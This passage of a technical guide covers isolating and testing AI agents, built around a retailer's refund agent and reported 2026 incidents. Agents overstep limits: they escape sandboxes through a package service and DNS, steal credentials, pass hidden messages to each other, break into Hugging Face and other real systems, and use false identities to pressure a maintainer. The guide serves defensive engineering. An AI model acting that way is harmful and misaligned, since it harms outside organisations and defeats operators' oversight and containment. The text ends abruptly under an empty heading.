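The safest rule for outbound traffic is to block everything except named destinations. A blocklist works badly because engineers would have to anticipate every harmful address. The refund agent in staging might need only the model service, the test versions of the payment and e-mail services, and a software package repository.

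A service that the sandbox is allowed to contact may be able to pass messages on to other systems. OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. Agents found flaws in that service and reached the internet through it. The retailer has to check what each permitted service can reach. If engineers load a fixed set of packages before the test and give the package store no outside connection, an agent that takes over the store still can't use it to get out.

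Engineers can easily forget about name look-ups when isolating a sandbox. Before contacting a website, a program usually uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numerical address. Nearly every program does this, so engineers may leave look-ups open after closing everything else. A look-up that reaches the public internet can carry information out of the sandbox and back in.

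The rule also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it, because an agent with administrator rights inside a sandbox can rewrite a firewall that runs there. OpenAI's plan after the July incident puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. It also includes controls to keep a workload from altering its own boundary.

### Keys that production refuses

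A network rule can fail because someone opened a connection for debugging and forgot to close it. The agent's credentials then determine what it can do. Suppose the retailer keeps customer records with an outside company. It opens a second account there for staging and gives the test agent a key that belongs only to that account. If a call from staging reaches the production service, the service rejects it because the key has no rights over production records. This check runs in production, so a mistake in the sandbox's settings can't turn it off.

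A test address inside a production account gives no such protection. If the records company accepts the same key at its test and live web addresses, only a line in a settings file keeps the agent away from real customers. If an engineer copies the wrong line, or the agent tries the other address, production accepts the key and carries out the call. Storing invented customers among real ones is no safer, since the agent can delete a real person's record by getting one digit of a customer number wrong.

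Staging keys help only if the agent can't also find a production key. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was working in staging when it found a key with access to production. On 19 July, agents under test at OpenAI stole access tokens from a machine they had compromised and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud secret store. Agents also often get too much access through an engineer's own login. OpenAI describes an internal model that noticed a missing resource and began logging in to other running machines. It got into machines under its owner's name but not into other employees' machines, probably because it was using its owner's access.

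Each test run should also have its own key, so that an operator can identify one run and cut it off. OpenAI had given many test workloads one shared key for the package service, and agents used it to leave one another messages there, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI withdrew the key from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were leaving messages in another way, so separate keys would not have been enough to stop the messages.

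### One mistaken deletion

Suppose an engineer asks the staging agent to remove duplicate test customers, and the agent calls `delete_customer(4021)`. The engineer has copied a settings file from production, so the tool sends the call to the production address, where 4021 is Anna's number. The layers deal with the mistake as follows:

| Layer | What it does to the call | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
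| Micro-VM | Nothing, because the call is an ordinary network message | Not applicable; this layer protects the host |
| Outbound rule | Blocks the connection, because production is not on the list | A missing rule, or a permitted service that forwards the call |
| Staging-only key | Production refuses the call | A key that works in both places, or a production key within the agent's reach |
| Separate data store | If the call goes to staging after all, it deletes an invented customer | Test and live records in one database |
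| Separate queue | Follow-up jobs go to a staging worker | A queue that production workers also read |
| Separate billing account | The payment provider closes a test account and no money moves | A live account at the payment provider |

A shared queue is dangerous because it can bypass both the network rule and the key. Deleting a customer often creates further jobs, such as erasing her order history. If the staging service puts such a job in a queue that production also uses, a production worker may pick it up and carry it out with the worker's own valid key, even though the staging agent never contacted production.

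Separate billing helps even when the agent makes no mistaken calls. An agent stuck in a loop can use up a shared spending limit or request quota, cutting production off from a service it needs. A staging account with its own low limit would stop the loop without affecting customers.

Two layers are much stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the network rule fails in one run in 100 and, independently, the agent has a production key in one run in 100, both happen in one run in 10,000. But an engineer who builds staging by copying production's entire configuration copies the network permissions and the keys together, so both failures could happen in close to one run in 100. The retailer can reduce this risk by generating staging's keys and network rules separately.

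Staging-only keys protect only the retailer's own systems. An agent with access to the open internet could still break into a stranger's website through a weak password, so outsiders depend mostly on the outbound rule for protection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had turned off some of the safeguards that released models have. They show how well sandboxes hold up against capable agents told to attack something, but not how often an agent that handles refunds would try to leave its sandbox.

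OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in containers without direct internet access. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the tens of thousands of agents were also meant to be isolated from one another. Agents got around both restrictions through the shared package service. They reached the internet on 8 July, found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. By Redwood's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

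Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's internal systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the following day. OpenAI began stopping the runs more than eleven days after the agents had reached the internet and six days after the break-in.

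OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

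Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the most instructive because the monitor worked and staff found the right agents, but nobody decided to stop them. In the earlier containment formula, this delay falls under decision time. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

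Responders still had work to do after stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting and initially cut all outbound traffic from the affected environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload of the main model's family was shut down, but they later found another copy in light use and shut it down on 29 July. An operator can't be sure of stopping every copy of an agent without a complete list of where the copies run.

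### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The runs used an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape from the environment to reach real systems.

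In the most serious case, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one organisation's application.

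Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest dated from April, about three months before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, long after the runs had ended. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published its account had not detected the activity. The registry's security system had removed the package after about an hour. The research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

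This kind of failure is hard to spot when a vendor is involved, because one organisation writes the agent's instructions and another configures the network. A retailer that rents a staging environment should run its own test of the connection instead of relying on the vendor's description.

### OpenAI's September incident

OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent reached the internet. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since the improvements.

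An OpenAI agent was doing a search task in training, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI's web filter blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the environment's DNS service could reach the outside world, and the agent used it to send the chatbot questions. After the first successful exchange, it sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

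Monitoring was far quicker than in July. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and the manual stop came about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were to pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the stop was about two hours late.

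OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it checks the repair. The August plan had also called for two layers of network isolation. Nothing OpenAI had installed by 20 September blocked the DNS route, and two layers give no protection on a route that neither covers. The full extent of that weekend's activity is uncertain. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

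### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident in the same summer, but it involved no escape. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

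Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI explains that AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task didn't require them.

The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the assumption that agents would use their internet access only for the intended purpose proved wrong. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

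AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI is now building finer network controls into its hacking exercises and will require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This suggests that when a test in a staging sandbox needs something from outside, the sandbox should allow access only to specific destinations for a stated purpose, such as downloading from one package store.

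### Check the isolation from inside

Anthropic concludes that careful checks of every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal its fault sooner. Such a check has to run inside the sandbox, with the agent's own permissions, because a diagram or settings page shows only what the engineers intended. In outline:

```
before each run:
    inside the sandbox, with the agent's own account:
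        try to reach outside test addresses:              must fail
        try to look up outside names:                     must fail
        ask each permitted service for outside content:   must fail
        look for production keys in files and settings:   must find none
    from a machine that can reach production:
        try the staging key on a harmless request:        must fail
    if any check gives the wrong result:                  do not start the agent
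    if the monitor did not report the attempts:           do not start the agent
```

The check needs to be repeated because, as OpenAI points out, several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap in the sandbox's isolation. The last line tests whether an attempt to get through triggers an alert as well as whether it is blocked, since a blocked attempt that nobody sees can't warn anyone about the next one.

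A check can only find the openings it tests for. A check that tested ordinary web connections but not name look-ups would have passed OpenAI's training environment on 20 September. A fixed list of checks would also have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to search for such weaknesses. These should cover more than a list written in advance, but the September incident shows that gaps remained after OpenAI's first round of repairs.

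Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete its task. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In some runs at AISI, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. A broken service double in a retailer's sandbox could have a similar effect, because an agent that can't issue a test refund may look for another way to pay the customer.

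### Alert on any outside contact

A sandbox that needs nothing from outside should have no outside traffic, so any attempt to connect out is worth an alert, even if it is blocked. There should be few false alarms. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. Agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. An alert on the blocked attempt, followed by a prompt stop, might have prevented the break-in.

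Reviewing a sample of transcripts is a poor substitute. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so the chance that a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one is

```
1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%
```

A network monitor covers every run and doesn't have to interpret the model's text. It is less effective when a test permits some internet access, because harmful traffic can then go to a permitted site. AISI's agents made many of their attempts to cause damage on GitHub, a public code-sharing platform that many legitimate tasks also require. For such tests, AISI is adding a monitor that tracks the agent's actions in real time and can block those outside the task.

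### Don't rely on what the agent believes

Anthropic's instructions may have made matters worse by ruling out internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

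Instructions about limits can reduce the problem. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions from its released products could cut models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and a single agent can be enough to cause an incident. Training against the behaviour isn't a guarantee either. OpenAI says its training signal already penalised what the agent did on 20 September.

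The retailer should therefore tell its staging agent exactly which systems and actions the test allows, but set up the network and keys as if the agent had never read those instructions. It should also not tell the agent that nothing in the environment is real, because an agent that believes this has less reason to be careful if the isolation fails.

### Put the stop outside the sandbox

A kill switch inside the sandbox may fail if the agent takes over the sandbox. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI began to take over a running test environment by replacing parts of it with versions they controlled. A stop command that depended on software in that environment might never have taken effect. Agents also read 956 secrets that day, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

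The retailer's kill switch for its staging sandbox should run in a separate account to which the agent has no key. It should be able to cut the network connection, pause the virtual machines and revoke the agent's credentials without relying on anything inside the sandbox. Dedicated hardware, such as NVIDIA offers with OpenShell, separates the switch from the agent further. The switch should also stop every run that uses the faulty environment, since the other agents there can exploit the same flaw.

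The staging stop should act without waiting for a person. In September, OpenAI's alert arrived within 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two and a half hours after that because the automatic shutdown failed and staff were unsure what to do. A controller outside the sandbox could cut the connection as soon as it detected outside contact, check whether traffic was still leaving, and shut down the machines if it was. Staff could then take their time deciding whether the alarm was real. A false alarm in production leaves customers waiting, but one in staging usually loses only a test run, so the retailer can set the staging stop to act on much weaker evidence than the production stop.

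## Making a test sandbox behave like production

A sandbox that keeps an agent away from real customers can still give a false picture of how it will treat them. If every test order contained a single item, the refund agent would pass all its trials even with the faulty instructions, because the error that made it overpay Ben occurs only when one of several items in an order is faulty. How much the retailer learns in staging depends on how closely the sandbox matches production in the ways that affect the agent's choices.

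### What has to match

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) borrows a scheme from robotics for classifying the differences between a simulation and reality. The two can differ in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes after an action, and how testers score the result.

A production-like sandbox first needs realistic data. tianpan.co's *Simulation Environments for Agent Testing*, an engineer's essay, gives the example of an agent that reads customer notes. The agent may reason differently about three-word notes than about three-paragraph ones, even though the database columns are the same. The sandbox also needs the same permissions as production. If the production agent needs approval for refunds over £100 and the staging agent doesn't, the trial never tests the approval step.

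Tools have to fail in staging the same way they fail in production, with the same error messages, because the agent uses those messages to choose its next step. They also have to be as slow as they are in production. If the staging payment service always answers in ten milliseconds, testers will never see what happens when the harness times out after five seconds and retries.

In production, other people may change records while the agent is using them. A staff member may refund Anna's kettle between the agent's look-up and its own refund call, which can't happen in a sandbox where the agent is alone. Finally, changes have to persist. If the agent refunds the kettle and looks up the order again, the order has to show the refund. Otherwise, the agent may reasonably conclude that the refund failed and issue another.

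### Copying the data

The most faithful test data are a copy of the real data, but a copy is expensive, goes out of date and contains people's private details. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, offers four types of sandbox whose limits and prices show this trade-off. All four copy the metadata (the fields, rules and settings, but not the records). They differ in how many records they hold and how often the customer may refresh them, according to Salesforce's *Sandbox Pricing* and *The AI Development Guide to Choosing the Right Sandbox*.

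| Sandbox type | Production records copied | Storage | Shortest time between refreshes | Price, as a share of net spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | 200 MB | 1 day | Included with licences |
| Developer Pro | None | 1 GB | 1 day | 5% |
| Partial Copy | A chosen sample | 5 GB | 5 days | 20% |
| Full Copy | All | As production | 29 days | 30% |

A company that spends £200,000 a year on the relevant products would pay £60,000 for a full copy. If it refreshed the copy as often as Salesforce allows, the data would still be two weeks old on average. If a retailer with a 30-day return window tests a refund agent on such a copy, nearly every order will be too old to return by the end of the refresh cycle, and the agent will correctly refuse refunds that it would grant in production. Engineers can prevent this by moving all the dates forward by the same number of days, preferably a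 multiple of seven so that weekdays stay the same.

Masking replaces private details with invented ones. The replacements have to be consistent. If a customer becomes "Maria Holt" in the order table but gets a different name in the payment table, the agent's look-ups will fail for a reason that doesn't exist in production. Masking should also keep the awkward features of the original data, such as missing postcodes, names with apostrophes and very long complaints. Free text is the hardest part to mask because customers write phone numbers and medical details into their messages. Blanking out every message would remove the risk, along with most of what the agent reads.

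Tests that share one copy of a database interfere with one another, because each run leaves changed records behind. Copy-on-write branches isolate the tests without a full copy for each. A branch starts as a set of references to a stored snapshot, and when a test changes a record, the database saves the changed part for that branch alone. If the snapshot takes up 500 GB and each run changes 50 MB, a hundred branches need about 505 GB in total, compared with 50 TB for a hundred full copies. Each run starts from the same state, and engineers delete the branch afterwards. They should branch from a masked snapshot, because a branch taken directly from production contains real customers' details.

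### Standing in for outside services

The retailer can copy its own database but not its payment provider. There are four common ways to stand in for an outside service.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Where it departs from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test mode | The vendor runs its own software on test accounts | Low, if the vendor has one | Errors, limits and notifications may differ |
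| Recorded responses | Software stores real responses and returns one when the agent repeats the call | Regular re-recording and removal of private details | Calls that nobody recorded |
| Hand-built stateful double | Engineers write a small program that keeps its own records | Engineers' time, again whenever the real service changes | Rules that the engineers didn't know about |
| Tool simulated by a language model | A model writes a plausible response to any call | Model fees, delay and checking | Responses that are false or contradict earlier ones |

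Test modes vary by vendor. According to tianpan.co's *The World Has No Staging Environment*, the payment company Stripe offers isolated sandboxes with test cards that simulate specific types of declined payment. Intuit concedes that error codes and rate limits in its sandbox for QuickBooks, its accounting software, can differ from those in production, and Gmail has no sandbox at all. An agent that uses all three services could be tested well only on Stripe.

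Recorded responses are exact as long as the agent makes the same calls that were recorded. Suppose engineers record the old refund agent as it looks up an order and pays a refund. If the repaired version first looks up the customer's earlier refunds, the recording has no response to that call. The simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) returns a default response when a call matches nothing in its table. *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates training data from real services, uses a language model to compare the new call with recorded ones. The model returns the stored response if the two calls mean the same thing, writes a new response based on stored ones if they differ in a minor detail, and otherwise returns a tool error. In Firefly's evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical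 to real ones.

An error is less misleading than a default response, but the repaired agent may react to it by skipping the new check and continuing as the old version did. The trial would then never test the change. Recordings also go out of date, and tianpan.co advises re-recording them on a schedule.

A stateful double can answer calls that nobody has made before, provided its developers know the service's rules, but many important rules are undocumented. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found them by experiment for *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark built on personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. They set up test accounts on the real services and made valid calls, then sent faulty ones and recorded the errors. The faulty calls had the wrong type of value, a missing field, a number out of range or a contradictory combination. A language model used these records to write a Python program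 for each tool that checks requests and keeps changes between calls. The retailer could build its payment double in the same way, using the provider's test mode.

ToolEmu simulated tools with a language model in 2023, while AppWorld (2024) used programmed copies of everyday apps. *SynthTools* (2025) compared a model-based simulator with 20 programmed tools and found that it gave the right result in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches occurred because the simulator checked for errors in a different order. If a request has both an expired login and an invalid amount, the real tool might report the login and the simulated one the amount, so the agent would try to fix a different problem.

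More context makes simulated tools much more convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. They asked a second model to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

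This is a strong result for realism, but a response can look real and still contain the wrong balance. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against this particular judge, so another judge might do better. Read-only access to live services also puts production keys within reach of the test system, which weakens isolation. A retailer can get some of the benefit from a masked snapshot instead. *EnvSimBench* (2026) offers a better check on correctness than a judge does, since it compares each simulated step with the answer that a program computes.

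### The refund agent's sandbox

tianpan.co recommends spending most of the effort on the few tools whose effects are hard to reverse, and using simple stand-ins for the rest. For the refund agent, those tools are the refund and the e-mail.

The order look-up runs on a branch of the masked order table. Engineers make sure that it includes orders with several items, partly refunded orders and orders that belong to someone other than the person writing. The refund tool connects to a payment double, which could work like this:

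```
when the agent asks to refund (payment, amount, key):
    if this key already has a refund:              return its reference number
    if the amount is more than is left to refund:  decline, "amount too large"
    otherwise, follow the test script for this attempt:
        "normal":        record the refund as queued, return a reference number
        "decline":       record nothing, return "card account closed"
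        "lost request":  record nothing, send no reply
        "lost reply":    record the refund as queued, send no reply
```

The last two cases look the same to the agent, so they test whether the harness checks for an existing refund before it tries again. If the harness retries with a new key after a lost reply, Ben receives £40 twice. The refund limit doesn't prevent this because £160 of his £200 order is still refundable. A test double that always accepts refunds would not expose this fault.

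The e-mail tool delivers to a captured outbox, a service double that accepts messages and stores them without sending any. A script plays the rest of the company. In some runs it refunds the item just before the agent does, and in others it changes the customer's address halfway through. After Ben's ticket, the test checks the records instead of the agent's own account of what it did:

```
refunds recorded:   exactly one, for £40
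outbox:             exactly one message, to Ben's test address, that promises £40
order record:       one item refunded, the others unchanged
sequence of calls:  look-up, then refund, then e-mail
```

The order matters even if the refund goes through in this run, because an agent that e-mails Ben first has promised him a refund that could still be declined.

### Simulated customers

The sandbox still needs someone to write to the agent, and developers often use a language model for this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works on 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Khan also used. An agent running on GPT-5.2 served 451 people acting as customers, and then 31 simulated customers on the same tasks.

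The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0% were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's turns. The agent did worse with models built specially to imitate users than with people, which the researchers attributed to these models' trouble following the task. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. On a set of 50 tasks, asking one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features of its behavior more human but reduced its overall resemblance to them.

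The participants were role-playing too, and a person who has really lost £40 may be angrier than someone with a paid assignment. Still, a gap of up to 14 percentage points is larger than many improvements a developer would hope to measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer could also start conversations with masked copies of real customers' first messages, so that at least the openings would be as vague as real ones.

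### How small errors add up

A sandbox whose responses are nearly always right can still get most long runs wrong somewhere. If each response is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* responses in a run are faithful is *pⁿ*. With 98% faithful responses and 50 calls:

```
0.98^50 ≈ 0.36
```

So only about 36% of the runs are faithful throughout. Anna's refund takes three tool calls, and in the same sandbox about 94% of runs that short would be faithful throughout. At the 94% accuracy that *SynthTools* measured, fewer than 5% of 50-call runs would be faithful throughout. To raise that to 90%, about 99.8% of the sandbox's responses would need to be faithful.

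In practice, sandbox errors are rarely independent. If they all come from one badly built tool, most runs that use it will behave differently from production, but the other runs won't be affected, so engineers should find out which tools cause the errors. An error may also make no difference, such as a wrong delivery date in a ticket about a broken kettle.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often one early error leads to a wrong final answer. The experiment changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as a different city, so the tool returned a real result for the wrong query. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the tasks that agents had completed correctly without the change, 55% went wrong with it. It was rare for agents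 to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly. The models are now outdated and the harness was crude, so newer agents may recover more often, but a single false response early in a run can clearly lead to a wrong final answer.

### Measuring fidelity

Engineers can use traces, the logs of what the agent did in production, to measure how closely individual sandbox responses match real ones. They restore the masked data to its state at the time of a trace, send each recorded call to the service doubles, and compare the responses with those in the trace. They should compare outcomes, amounts and error types, and ignore reference numbers and times, which always differ. They should also score each kind of response separately, because if 97% of production refunds succeed, a double that accepts every refund scores 97% overall while getting every decline wrong.

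Next, engineers compare whole runs. The most useful trial is to give the agent version already in production last month's tickets in the sandbox, then compare its rates of refunds, overpayments and errors with what it really did. The agent and the tickets are the same, so a consistent difference comes from the sandbox. Single runs are unreliable because an agent may handle the same ticket differently each time. In Gurram's work, one of two identical runs of the same model was right and the other wrong in about 15% of cases.

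Williams and colleagues used this comparison on ChatGPT. They took conversations with an existing model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used these responses to predict how often the new model would misbehave in 20 categories after release, and later checked the predictions against production. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

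The simulation did worst at predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed. This suggests that matching production's tools and settings can matter more to an operator than using the latest tickets.

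Other comparisons of simulated and real environments found smaller gaps. Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with both simulated and real tools, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. Chance could explain that difference, although one model gave such answers noticeably less often with real tools. The pilot tested only one kind of fault and is weak evidence about refunds. In robotics, *RobotAgentBench* (2026) ran matched tasks 30 times each in simulation and on a real robot. Codex with GPT-6 Astra averaged 34.2 in simulation and 31.9 on the real robot.

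The scoring method can hide a gap or create one. In Gurram's experiment, a panel of language models that read only the final answers put the effect of the wrong argument at 2.5 percentage points, while a check of the actual calls and records put it at 22. Checking records isn't always enough, though. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check. For refunds, the retailer should still trust the database first, because a customer who received £200 instead of £40 may well report that the conversation was successful.

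### When the model recognises the test

Even a faithful sandbox can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Responses that the researchers generated from real conversations were much harder to tell from real use.

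A model that can identify a test when asked may not change its behaviour in response. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it and internally representing the difference between a test and real use can vary partly independently. The evidence on behaviour reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is mixed. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning and found that thoughts about being tested generally made the models less likely to act covertly against their instructions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found small effects at most. Awareness can also make behaviour worse, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation and published a harmful package.

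If recognition does improve behaviour, staging results come out too good. Suppose that the refund agent overpays in 0.5% of runs when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't, and that it recognises a test in 60% of staging runs but wrongly suspects one in 5% of production runs:

```
staging:     0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 2%  =  1.1%
production:  0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 2%  ≈  1.9%
```

Staging would show little more than half the true rate, and more runs would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong figure.

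AISI's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says a model may suspect a test because of the environment, which engineers can make less suspicious, or because the task is a high-stakes situation in which nobody would yet use a model. Refunds are an ordinary task, so the retailer can concentrate on the environment and avoid customers called Test User 1, prices that are all round numbers and accounts with no history. Any limits on which systems the agent may use should also appear in its production instructions, so that they don't reveal the test. To check the result, engineers can give a separate model unlabelled runs from staging and production and see whether it can tell them apart.

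### Dry runs, shadow runs and small releases

In a dry run, the agent works as usual but its tools only log what they would have done. This is easy to add and shows whether the agent writes sensible requests. tianpan.co calls it "mostly theater", because the outside service never sees the request. The log can't show that the service would have rejected a refund, or that creating an invoice would have e-mailed the customer. The tool also has to return something, usually a made-up success. The agent's context then includes a refund that isn't in the order table, so its later steps are weak evidence of what it would do in production.

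In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live ticket and reads current data, while the gateway records its writes instead of passing them on. The old version or staff deal with the customer, and engineers compare the two sets of decisions. If the new version had proposed £200 for Ben and a member of staff had paid £40, engineers would have seen the difference on the first day, and the £200 would not have been paid. Shadow runs find odd cases that nobody thought to put in the sandbox, and the model has few signs that it is in a trial.

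Shadow runs, like dry runs, become less realistic after the first withheld write. Customers never see the new version's messages, so the run can't show how they would have replied. The new version needs a key that can read production data, and the service should reject any writes made with that key in case the gateway misses one. Even reading can have side effects. For example, opening a message may mark it as read, causing a colleague to overlook it.

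Only a release shows both the agent's real actions and the real reactions to them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends phased deployment, in which operators increase an agent's access and independence step by step. tianpan.co suggests starting with 1% of traffic. The retailer might also have staff approve any refund over £50, so that mistakes in the first week stay small.

A small release says little about rare faults. If the retailer handles 10,000 tickets a day, 1% gives 700 in a week. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tickets has about an even chance of not appearing in them at all, and would then affect ten customers a day at full volume. If the week passes without any fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, by the usual 95% standard:

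```
highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of tickets = 3 / 700 ≈ 0.43%
```

The tickets also have to be typical. If staff send the new version only simple tickets, a week without faults doesn't show how it would handle the rest, so software should assign customers to it at random. Some faults also depend on volume. One agent may stay well within the payment provider's request limit while a hundred exceed it, and their retries can then make the overload worse. Each increase in traffic is therefore a new trial on real customers, and the staff who run it need a way to stop it that they have already practised.

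## Testing that the kill switch works

The retailer's staff can practise stopping the refund agent in its staging sandbox, where a refund issued after the stop order moves no real money. They start the agent on a batch of invented tickets, give the stop order at a chosen moment, and check the service doubles' logs for the agent's last side effect.

### One drill

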